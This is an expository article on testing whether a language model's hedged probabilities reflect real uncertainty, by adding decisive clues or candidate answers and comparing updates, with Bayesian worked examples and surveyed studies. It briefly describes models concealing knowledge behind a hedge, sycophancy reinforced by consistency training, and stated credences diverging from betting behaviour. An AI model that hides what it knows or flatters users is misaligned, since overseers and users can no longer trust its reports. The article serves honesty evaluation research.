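# Testing whether a language model's hedged answers reflect real uncertainty by giving it decisive evidence

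## What the clue test is and the argument behind it

The clue test is a way to find out why a language model hedged. A model hedges when it does not favour one answer, either in words ("it is unclear") or by giving a probability near the middle. The tester asks a question that the model hedges on, asks it again with a clue that settles the answer, and compares the two responses. If the model hedged because it lacked the information, the second response should be firm. If it hedges on such questions whatever information it is given, the second response should look like the first.

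Suppose a tester asks two models whether an unsigned portrait was painted after 1900. Both read the same short museum catalogue entry, which gives no information about the date, and each puts the probability at 0.5. The tester then adds a laboratory report showing that the lowest layer of paint contains titanium white, a pigment that went on sale only in the twentieth century. One model moves to 0.99, while the other repeats 0.5, perhaps adding that unsigned works are difficult to date. Their first answers were identical, so nobody could have used those answers to tell the two models apart.

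The model that moved was honestly uncertain: it hedged because its information did not favour an answer. The model that stayed put is a default hedger, which hedges whatever its information supports. (A model may also hold information that favours an answer and hedge all the same. That is concealed knowledge, and it complicates the picture.)

A hedge alone is a poor guide to whether a model is really uncertain. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged unprompted on questions with known answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge does carry some information about ignorance. But more than a third of the hedged answers were right, though some of these were presumably lucky guesses. The degree of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1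 is perfect separation.

### Why checking answers against each other is not enough

When someone knows the right answers, scoring penalizes a model that always hedges. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to every question gets a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of exactly 0.25, and using any real information would improve that score. But nobody can compute a Brier score for questions whose outcome is decades away or whose answer no human can work out.

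For such cases, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other instead of whether they are correct. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, one of the two forecasts is wrong, even though nobody can yet tell which. The simplest test is the negation check, which requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to one. Across 175 pairs of forecasting questions, GPT-3.5-turbo missed by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%, though both models are now outdated. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten checks and measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could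 make by betting against the model's inconsistent probabilities.

The default hedger passes the negation check because it gives 0.5 to both "the portrait dates from after 1900" and "the portrait dates from 1900 or earlier". The two probabilities sum to one, so the trader's guaranteed profit is zero. No other constant answer passes, since a model that always answered 0.7, for example, would total 1.4. The default hedger would have done better on this check than OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trying to forecast and was one of the strongest reasoning models of its day. It exceeded Paleka and colleagues' violation threshold on 58% of the negation pairs they built from forecasting sites.

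They acknowledge that a bad forecaster could pass this check and two of their others by giving 50% to every question. But they expect a wide variety of checks to be hard to satisfy without a consistent model of the world.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already encountered the same loophole in training, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They trained a small probe to judge from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true, and penalised it by the squared gap between the probability of a claim and one minus the probability of its negation. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything incurs no penalty. They therefore added a second term, the square of the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 0.25 when both are 0.5 and zero only when one of them is zero. This is a sensible fix for the clear-cut yes-no questions they were concerned with,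 but it would penalise honest hedges as heavily as habitual ones if applied to a model's answers on questions it cannot settle.

This matters more when such rules are used to train a model as well as grade it. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself across samples or rewordings, and needs few or no labelled answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, call it a natural fit for present-day training but warn that "consistency is not the same as correctness". On their account, it tends to reinforce misbehaviour that is already stable, and in their experiments it generally amplified sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion). They did not study hedging, but always answering 0.5 is also very stable behaviour, so consistency training might reinforce it too. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical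 Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related collapse, in which a medical model trained only for agreement across paraphrases ended up giving the same answer to every question.

The clue test holds the question fixed and changes the information, unlike the negation check, which compares answers to different questions on the same information.

### How far a clue should move an answer

Working out how far the answer should move takes a little probability theory. A credence is the probability that a model gives to a claim. A language model's reported credence is the probability it states, while its private credence is the probability that its other behaviour, such as the bets it places, would support. The argument does not depend on the model having beliefs in any richer sense.

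The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose laboratories would report titanium white in the lowest layer of 99 out of every 200 portraits painted after 1900, and of 1 out of every 200 older ones, through contamination or a mislabelled sample. The likelihood ratio is then 99 to 1, even though fewer than half of the later portraits would show the pigment. A clue can be decisive, in the sense that accepting it leaves almost no room for more than one answer, even if nobody would have predicted it, as long as it is much rarer when the other answer is true.

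Bayes' rule gives the credence that a rational reasoner should hold after seeing the clue. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1-p):

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

A model that starts at 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1. The laboratory report multiplies those odds by 99, giving 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99. A model that starts at 0.1, perhaps because the sitter's clothes look Victorian, goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 11 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. A model that was almost sure of the earlier date, at 0.01, ends at odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. That answer is correct for this model, but a tester who didn't know its starting point would mistake it for a hedge.

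Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

On this scale, the 99-to-1 clue adds about 4.6 (in natural logarithms) to any starting credence. The first model's credence moves from 0 to 4.6 and the second's from -2.2 to 2.4. In plain probability, the first rises by 0.49 and the second by 0.82, so someone comparing raw percentages would wrongly conclude that the second model had responded more strongly.

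*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) applies this identity by comparing the change in a model's log odds with the log likelihood ratio that the same model assigned to the evidence. In all the models tested, which had at most about 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, the changes tended to be smaller than the ratios implied. The default hedger is the extreme case, because it stays at 0.5 after receiving the laboratory report. It treats the report as having a likelihood ratio of 1, as though the pigment had no bearing on the date.

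### The argument in four premises

The argument for the test runs as follows.

1. An honestly uncertain model lacks information that would settle the question.
2. The clue supplies that information.
3. The model understands the clue and accepts it.
4. The model's reported credence follows its private credence.

Therefore the model's answer should move sharply towards the side that the clue supports.

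The conclusion needs all four premises, so an answer that doesn't change shows only that at least one of them is false. Default hedging violates premise 4, because the model gives a middling answer whatever its information supports. To conclude that a model is hedging by default, a tester has to rule out failures of the other three premises, each of which can be false even when the model is honest.

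Premise 1 fails when the hedge reflects chance rather than missing knowledge, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Even when knowledge is missing, two answers of 0.5 can rest on very different amounts of evidence, so new evidence can shift them at different rates. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this property the weight of a belief.

Premise 2 fails when the clue is weaker than the tester supposes, or when it answers a related question instead of the one asked. For example, titanium white in a retouched corner of a painting dates the restoration but not the original work. The risk is greatest when the tester does not know the answer, which is when people want the test, because the tester then has no independent way to confirm that the clue supports the answer it seems to support.

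Premise 3 covers both comprehension and trust, and there is good evidence that trust matters. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models give a probability in separate calls, first without and then with one added sentence. Human annotators had decided in advance which way the sentence should move the probability. In all 15 configurations of model and access method, the average movement was in the annotated direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. When Jhang changed the words introducing the sentence from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that", the movement shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations, and the other two showed no clear effect. Jhang makes no claim about the right size of an update, since the annotations give only a direction.

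Bayes' rule requires some discount for hearsay. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) works out the update for a candidate answer from a source that is right with probability r. With only two possible answers, the likelihood ratio reduces to r/(1-r), so a ratio of 99 to 1 requires a source that is right 99 times in 100. If the model treats the source as right four times in five, the ratio is 4 to 1, and a model that starts at 0.5 should move only to 0.8. A tester who expects 0.99 might well mistake 0.8 for continued hedging.

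On premise 4, there is direct evidence that what a model does can differ from what it reports. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) elicited probabilities from seven models on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave the models the market's odds and had them bet. In every version of the set-up, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time. Some of this may be clumsy betting, although most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. Either way, a model's stated probability, whether 0.5 or 0.99, is not a safe guide to how it will act.

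### From "it moved" to "it was uncertain"

The four premises imply that an honestly uncertain model will move. The reverse inference, from a sharp move to an honest earlier hedge, is weaker because some other models will move too. These include a model prone to deference, which adopts whatever the prompt asserts, and a model that had the answer all along and drops its hedge once the clue has made the answer safe to give.

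If we treat the second answer as evidence about the model, Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the inference is. Suppose an honestly uncertain model moves sharply in 95 trials out of 100, a default hedger in 5, and a deferential model in 95. A sharp move then multiplies the odds of honest uncertainty against default hedging by 19, but leaves the odds of honest uncertainty against deference unchanged. These figures are invented, but a sharp move barely changes the odds against deference whenever deferential models move about as often as honestly uncertain ones.

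The size of a model's update is ambiguous in the same way. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracked models as they read up to 16 pieces of evidence on a scientific question. A version of Qwen3 moved farthest towards the truth, by a factor of about 2.7 in the odds, and Claude Opus 5 moved least, by a factor of about 1.4. The larger movement could be a strong response to useful evidence or what the paper calls "indiscriminate overreaction", and we can't tell which from its size.

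Text with no bearing on the question can also shift a model's answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo science questions with supporting passages taken from other questions. Its average confidence fell from 0.851 with no passage to 0.714, although by their definition irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged. That model is several generations old, but the result is still reason enough to compare the real clue with a placebo clue, which is added text of similar length and tone that has no bearing on the answer. Only movement that the placebo does not produce then counts as an effect of the real clue.

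## Why two answers of 50 percent can respond differently to the same clue

The clue test assumes that an honestly uncertain model lacks a piece of information, so its answer should move sharply once it gets that information. But a model can be honestly uncertain in other ways, and in some of them its answer should move only slightly or not at all. A coin shows the differences most clearly.

### Four people who say 0.5

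Suppose four people each put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.5. Ann has seen the coin land heads once and tails once, so she has almost no information. Ben has seen twenty heads in forty tosses, so he has a good deal of information, and it is balanced. Carla has tested the coin thoroughly and knows it is fair. Dev has seen nothing and doesn't think ignorance justifies any particular number. He says 0.5 only because the tester insisted on a number.

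Assume that Ann and Ben began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule then gives this probability of heads on the next toss:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For Ann this is 2/4 and for Ben 21/42, so both say 0.5. Everyone then watches sixteen more tosses, and twelve land heads. Ann's probability rises to 14/20, or 0.70, while Ben's rises only to 33/58, or about 0.57. Carla stays at 0.5 and attributes the run to luck, because a fair coin gives twelve or more heads in sixteen tosses about one time in 26.

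The table adds two other clues, both about the toss in question. Dev's row needs a separate explanation, which comes further on.

| Who says 0.5 | After 12 heads in 16 more tosses | After a witness who is right 99 times in 100 reports heads | After seeing the coin land heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (one head in two tosses) | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Ben (twenty heads in forty) | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Carla (knows the coin is fair) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
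| Dev (no precise credence) | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |

Ann and Ben respond differently in the first column because the sixteen tosses are a stronger clue for Ann than for Ben. This is consistent with the rule that a clue adds the same amount to the log odds from any starting credence, because the rule applies to clues of equal strength. Both began at even odds, so each one's new odds equal the likelihood ratio of the clue, which is 14 to 6 (about 2.3) for Ann and 33 to 25 (about 1.3) for Ben. The sixteen tosses are evidence about the next toss only because they are evidence about the coin's bias, and Ben had less left to learn about the bias.

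Given how the coin landed, the witness's report doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so the likelihood ratio is 99 to 1 for Ann, Ben and Carla. A clue about the answer therefore changes their estimates by the same amount. Only a partial clue about the process behind the answer shows how much each of them already knew.

Two models might both give a probability of 0.5 that an unsigned portrait was painted after 1900, but for different reasons. One has read the records of a thousand unsigned portraits from the same collection, half of them painted after 1900. The other knows nothing about the collection. If the tester adds that twelve of the next sixteen portraits in the catalogue date from after 1900, the second model should move much further than the first. If the tester adds the laboratory report on the paint, both should move to 0.99. A tester who wants to catch default hedging should therefore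 prefer the laboratory report, because the right response to it doesn't depend on how much the model had read.

### When there is nothing to find out

Carla's case is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and doesn't shrink with more knowledge about the coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as that knowledge is gained. Ann has both kinds, because she doesn't know the bias and would still be unsure of the next toss if she did.

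*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this division makes sense only relative to a model of the situation. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in flight could predict the toss better than chance, and for that person the uncertainty would be epistemic. The paper therefore defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment can reduce, so what counts as epistemic depends on which experiments are available. Before the toss, no tester could give Carla a decisive clue, and she would be correct to stay at 0.5. Once the coin has landed and someone's hand is covering it, she still says 0.5, but a tester could now give her a decisive clue.

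They measure the reducible part by expected information gain, the average drop in entropy from an experiment. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-no question it is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. By this measure, a clue about the process, such as one more practice toss, should remove only about 0.03 bits of Ann's uncertainty about the next toss, 0.0004 bits of Ben's and none of Carla's. Seeing the toss in question removes the whole bit for each of them.

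Questions with several good answers are harder to classify. If someone asks when "the war" ended without saying which war, a model may reasonably spread its credence over several dates. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that one earlier paper counted this uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the paper proposed asking the user for clarification to reduce it. By that paper's own definition, the uncertainty is epistemic, because a clarification removes it. But some questions still have several good answers after every clarification, and a model may honestly keep hedging on those.

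### How philosophers have described the difference

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it "increases the weight of an argument". Ben's forty tosses left him with the same probability as Ann but much more weight. Peden (2018) keeps to Keynes's phrase because others use "weight of evidence" for different things. Lawyers, for example, usually use it to mean the balance of the evidence, which is the same for Ann and Ben.

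The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that weight and balance are different features of a state of belief, and that a single probability records only the balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out the main reply, which draws on Brian Skyrms's notion of resilience. A resilient probability changes little when new evidence arrives. On this view, a reasoner with precise probabilities already represents weight in their conditional probabilities, the ones they would adopt after each possible observation. Ann's probability of heads given twelve heads in sixteen more tosses is 0.70 and Ben's is 0.57, so their conditional probabilities capture the difference in weight that their current probabilities leave out.

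Resilience is the more useful idea for testing a model, because a tester can observe it by adding evidence. But it doesn't explain everything people wanted weight to explain. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one they know nothing about. If they assign each coin a 0.5 probability of heads, the two bets have the same expected value, and resilience gives no reason to prefer either. The encyclopedia's author concedes that a theory could add a bonus for resilience, but also counts this as a departure from orthodox probability theory.

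Joyce proposed representing a state of belief by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. Carla's set contains only 0.5. Dev sees himself as knowing nothing about the coin, so his set would contain every number from 0 to 1. One attraction of the proposal is that it allows for suspending judgement. A person with a precise probability must find at least one side of every bet acceptable, because a bet worth -e to one side is worth e to the other. Dev can turn down both sides. An example from Adam Elga makes Dev's reluctance easier to understand. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how confident you are that the next object will be toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to support any exact number.

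A tester who sees an answer of 0.5 can't tell whether it came from Carla or Dev, even if defenders of precise probabilities are right that 0.5 is already the most noncommittal answer for a coin.

The width of the set is not a reliable measure of the weight of evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses who disagree, one saying that the coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. Their testimony is more evidence than having no witnesses, but it needn't narrow the set.

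### Belief inertia

Dev's position has an awkward consequence, which philosophers call belief inertia. He updates an imprecise credence by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in the set. Suppose the witness who is right 99 times in 100 reports heads. The member at 0.5 moves to 0.99, the one at 0.01 moves to 0.5, and the one at 0.0001 moves only to about 0.01. The report multiplies each member's odds by 99, so for any probability between 0 and 1, some member started with the right odds to end up there. The updated set therefore still covers everything between 0 and 1.

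A stronger witness makes no difference, because even a likelihood ratio of a billion to one only means dividing by a billion. Dev leaves this state only when a clue makes the answer certain, as seeing the coin does. Until then, he may keep saying 0.5 if the tester keeps asking for a number.

This is a problem for the clue test as well as for Dev. He lacks the information, the clue supplies it by any ordinary standard, he accepts the clue, and he reports his state of mind as faithfully as he can with one number. All four premises of the argument for the test seem to hold, yet his answer doesn't move. The argument therefore works only if we also assume that the model starts with credences that an imperfect clue can shift.

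Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem inertia is for the theory of imprecise credence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, criticizes the view that the set should include every credence function compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. For example, if Dev's set ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the witness's report would move it to between about 0.92 and 0.999, which is clearly not a hedge.

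For repeated tosses, Dev can learn even if he starts with the full range, provided that he limits the weight of the priors he considers. Suppose the priors disagree about how likely heads is, but each counts for only two tosses, as the uniform prior does. After twelve heads in sixteen tosses, his range has shrunk to between 12/18 and 14/18, or about 0.67 to 0.78. In the first column of the table, Dev was stuck because his set included priors so heavy that sixteen tosses could not shift them. Limiting the weight doesn't help with the witness's report on a single toss, because the set still contains probabilities as close to zero as we like. Most uses of the clue test are more like the single toss than the repeated tosses.

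Both escapes require someone to choose the limits, and nothing about an unknown coin gives Dev a reason to begin his range at 0.1 instead of 0.01. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this problem as a dilemma for evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. An imprecise reasoner can stay stuck, or can escape in ways that apparently conflict with evidentialism again. Lyon (2017) instead interprets imprecise probabilities as a model of vague credence, partly with a related objection in mind, the "inductive learning problem".

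Probably no language model keeps a set of probabilities and updates each one. But a model that answers "anywhere from 0 to 100 percent" both before and after a strong clue is still doing what one serious theory of rational belief recommends. A tester can avoid this issue by asking for a single best estimate, though that number may be as arbitrary as Dev's.

### Measuring the weight of a model's belief

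Ann and Ben keep track of how many tosses they have seen. Whether language models do anything similar is an empirical question that takes some care to answer. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a system that searches for surprising scientific hypotheses, samples true-or-false answers from a model and treats them as coin tosses. This estimates the model's credence, but the weight in the calculation comes from the number of samples the researchers choose to draw. A hundred evenly split answers would count for ten times as much as ten, even though they came from the same model in the same state.

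Li and colleagues distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction is worth. To measure weight, they gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, some evidence about a coin and asked for an estimate. Then they added new tosses and asked again.

To calculate the weight, they varied the share of heads in the old evidence (π) and in the new tosses (κ), and fitted this equation to the model's later estimates:

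p_after = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a measures how strongly the old evidence still affects the estimate, and S how strongly the new tosses do. If there are m new tosses, the weight is

w = m × a / S

For an ideal reasoner who starts from a uniform prior and has seen n tosses, a is n/(n+m+2) and S is m/(n+m+2), so the weight w is exactly n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is about 0.78, S is about 0.20, and w is 64. Using a ratio helps when a model squeezes all its probabilities towards the middle, because a and S shrink by the same factor and the weight stays the same.

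The old evidence was either a record, which listed the outcomes in order as a string of H's and T's, or a summary, which gave only the counts. An ideal reasoner would treat the two identically. The nine models gave 64 observations the weight of between 20 and 53 in a record, and between 9 and 151 in a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

These differences appear even without the equation. In the six models they ran on their own machines, Li and colleagues found records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced estimates within two percentage points of each other. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. Only Qwen3-32B responded equally to the two, and only when the question was about the next toss. When asked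 how many heads to expect in the next hundred, it gave the summary about five times the weight of the record.

That effect of the question is perhaps the most troubling result for anyone designing a clue test. After a source had told Llama-3.1-8B the coin's rate of heads, new tosses did not change the model's estimate of how many of the next hundred would be heads. When asked about only the next toss, the model did revise the rate, and it gave the source's figure the weight of 54 observations. A reasoner with a single state of belief should use the same rate to answer both questions.

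Li and colleagues propose that these models work out their estimate again from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. The weight is whatever a model recovers from that rereading. They tested this by preventing Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 outcomes in a record of 64. Its predictions then followed the record about a third as strongly as before, and the weight fell to 29% of its earlier value. This fits their proposal, although they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether the model stores weight separately.

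Stronger support comes from letting models reason before they answer. Three of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, then wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They gave both a record and a summary of 64 observations a weight between 58 and 67 in every case. Without reasoning, they had given the record a weight of 17 to 30 and the summary 16 to 107. The answers seem to depend on the written count, since they followed it even when it was wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B changed the answer, the model gave the answer that its count implied.

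Newer commercial models did fairly well, though Li and colleagues could observe only their replies. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the record 67 to 72 and the summary only 39 to 49. Li and colleagues could not switch off Claude's reasoning, which may explain part of its result. These tests all used coins, where the evidence can be counted. When a source only asserted a rate, the three models that reasoned before answering disagreed about how to combine it with new tosses, and it isn't obvious how they would treat a laboratory report.

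### What to make of a small update

If an ideal reasoner barely changed its estimate after a partial clue about the process, that would show it already had plenty of evidence or knew the chances. We can't draw the same conclusion from a language model's small update, because the model may respond weakly even when it has no evidence. Li and colleagues estimated how many observations each model's starting assumptions about a coin were worth. The number is 2 for an ideal reasoner with a uniform prior, but it was 887 for Llama-3.1-8B when asked about the next hundred tosses. At that weight, twelve heads in sixteen tosses would move an estimate of 0.5 by less than half a percentage point. Qwen3.8-27B's starting assumptions were worth only about 7 observations, so the strength of these assumptions varies a great deal between models. Strong starting assumptions may also contribute to the under-updating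 that Imran and colleagues found when they compared models with their own likelihoods, and could affect tests that show a model a candidate answer and measure how far its credence moves.

A model with a firmly held belief and a default hedger can both ignore new evidence, so S is near zero for both. The tester can distinguish them by changing the old evidence, for example from a record of 25% heads to one of 75% heads. The model with the firm belief should start from a different estimate for each record, while the default hedger answers 0.5 for both. In the equation, a is large for the first model and zero for the default hedger.

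Even this check can mislead. When Li and colleagues varied a record of 64 tosses in this way, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate for the next hundred tosses moved by about one percentage point, so the model looked almost exactly like a default hedger. But the probability it gave to H as the next letter in the sequence moved by about 37 points. The model had picked up the evidence, but its estimate for the next hundred tosses barely reflected it. A tester who sees no movement should at least ask the question another way before concluding that the model hedges by default.

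An average can also hide two different responses. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a summary and then sixteen new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next hundred tosses repeated the old proportion. The other answers used the new evidence in various ways. The average looked like a cautious update, even though most answers contained no update. It's therefore worth sampling the second answer several times and looking at the spread.

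The layout of the clue matters too. When the sixteen new outcomes continued on the same line as a record of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next letter did not change. When they began on a new line, labeled as new observations, the prediction changed almost twice as much as an ideal reasoner's would. Before drawing conclusions from a small update, a tester should put the clue on its own line and, for evidence that can be counted, let the model write out the counts.

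## Measuring ignorance by showing a model a candidate answer

A laboratory report makes a good clue, but someone has to commission one for every portrait. A possible answer is the easiest clue to supply because it needs no research. The tester puts it in the prompt as if somebody had already given it, then asks the question again. For the unsigned portrait, the prompt would contain a question about its date, the answer "1912", and the question again.

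The method assumes that a model that hasn't learned the date will tend to repeat "1912" when shown it, because the candidate adds information. If a question has many good answers and the model has learned how often people give each one, another example adds no information and shouldn't change the model's output. If models do respond this way, the amount of copying separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and nobody needs to know the correct answer.

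Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, apply the distinction to single words. For example, Sweden is the only country that can correctly follow "Vänern is the largest lake in", while many words can follow "Vänern is".

In the coin example, seeing a candidate answer is like seeing another toss of the same coin, not the toss in question. Carla knows the coin is fair, so she should ignore it. Someone who knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails should become certain that the toss in question landed the same way.

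### Hints before 2024

These methods build on a slightly older observation from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. Their 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78% without further training.

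They also gave the model hints for school maths problems, and its confidence generally rose as they revealed more of the solution. Hints with faulty working raised its confidence less than sound hints did, but still raised it somewhat. Hints from other problems lowered its confidence, much as irrelevant passages did when Kim and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5-turbo.

All these hints gave the model either an article to search or lines of working to check. In 2024, two groups used hints that contained only an answer.

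### The In-Context Learning Test

Ahdritz and colleagues call their version the In-Context Learning Test. It works on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The steps are:

1. Give the model a passage that breaks off partway, and take its most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a new prompt. It contains the passage with the candidate added, then a marker that signals a new document, then the passage again without the candidate.
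3. Run each new prompt through the same model and record the probabilities it gives to the next token.
4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities.
5. Keep the lowest entropy. A low value means that at least one candidate made the model nearly certain, and the test counts this as a sign of missing knowledge.

Suppose a model completing "Vänern is the largest lake in" assigns probabilities of 0.4 to Sweden, 0.3 to Finland and 0.3 to Norway, for an entropy of about 1.6 bits. When the first copy of the passage ends with "Finland", the model assigns 0.95 to Finland and 0.025 to each of the other two, and the entropy drops to about 0.3 bits. This drop correctly reveals the model's ignorance, even though Finland is the wrong answer.

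The marker between the two copies indicates that they are separate documents. A knowable fact should appear in other documents too, so seeing it in one is useful evidence about the other, but if the choice of word was open, one document's continuation is little help in predicting another's.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to copy selectively at all by training one of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions written in ones and zeros. The first digit of each question marked its type. Fixed questions kept a single randomly drawn answer, so the model could memorise it. Resampled questions got a new random answer each time they came up. In the examples they report, the trained model initially gave both possible answers roughly equal probability. When they added the same question and an answer to the prompt, the model consistently moved towards that answer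 on fixed questions, whether it was right or wrong, but ignored it on resampled ones.

This is exactly what the claim predicts, but the conditions were ideal because the first digit marked when copying would help. Ordinary text has no such label.

On real text, nobody can say for certain how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ignorance, so the researchers used a larger model as a judge. When LLaMA 7B was unsure of the next token and LLaMA 30B or 65B was almost certain, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. When the larger model was about as unsure as the smaller one, they counted it as aleatoric. They used passages from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger model couldn't have memorised them.

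With LLaMA 7B as the model under test, the lowest entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. This baseline is weak by design because each comparison included only tokens on which the model had been about equally unsure. With LLaMA 30B under test and LLaMA 65B as the judge, the AUROC was 0.61 against a baseline of 0.55. This judge is only about twice the size of the model under test, so it is probably a poorer guide to what the smaller model is missing.

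These results are better than chance but modest. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained a linear probe on LLaMA 7B's activations to predict whether LLaMA 30B would be certain. The probe scored 0.94 in an entropy range where the copying test scored 0.71. LLaMA 7B's activations therefore contained much more information about which gaps were knowable than its copying revealed.

Some of the test's apparent errors may be errors in the labels, which depend on the larger model's uncertainty. If neither model knows the population of a small district in Yemen, the smaller one may copy whatever number is in the prompt, which correctly indicates that it lacks the knowledge. But the case is labeled aleatoric because the larger model is uncertain too, so the test's correct result counts as an error. Ahdritz and colleagues say that the test often goes wrong when the larger model also lacks knowledge.

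A more serious concern is how much the result depends on the start-of-document marker. Removing it lowered the AUROC for LLaMA 7B, with LLaMA 30B as judge, from 0.68 to 0.56, no better than the baseline. (The paper's main results give 0.71 for the same pair.) Replacing it with an end-of-document marker gave 0.62.

They also tried random tokens in place of the model's own top candidates. Most random tokens would make no sense as the next word, yet the AUROC fell only to 0.61. The test therefore seems to measure, in good part, the model's general tendency to repeat whatever token it is shown rather than its response to a plausible answer.

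The test failed on Pythia, another family of open models, where its AUROC was 0.53 or 0.54, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for the original entropy. Pythia models of every size tended to repeat the context word for word regardless of the prompt, so the test could not separate what they had learned from what they hadn't. Ahdritz and colleagues found no clear cause, but they suspect the markers are responsible, because Pythia's vocabulary has a marker only for the end of a text.

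### Letting a model look at a second answer

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar intuition, that a student who doesn't know the answer can improve a guess by looking at a neighbour's paper, while an expert gains nothing by it. But it changes how the model is trained, so that the amount of copying has a precise meaning.

For every question, the training data contains two answers that the same source gave independently. The model learns to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second given the first. The test after training is to present one of the model's own answers as the first and measure how much this raises the probability the model assigns to the same answer as the second.

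The reason for collecting two answers is that ordinary calibration doesn't distinguish chance from a model's ignorance. If a model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, half of the coins to which it gives a 50% chance of heads land heads. This can happen because every coin is fair, or because half the coins always land heads, the other half always land tails, and the model can't tell them apart. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it also correctly estimates the variance of the true probabilities around its prediction, which is zero for the fair coins and 0.25 for the mixture.

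Tossing each coin once can't distinguish the two situations, since half the tosses are heads in both, but tossing each coin twice can. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain this with X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. If every scan is ambiguous, two doctors who judge independently will disagree on about half of them. If half the bones clearly need a cast and the rest clearly don't, the doctors will always agree.

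For any answer y, the variance is

V(y) = p(y) × (p(y given y) − p(y))

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to y with no answer in view, and p(y given y) is the probability it gives to y when the other answer is already y.

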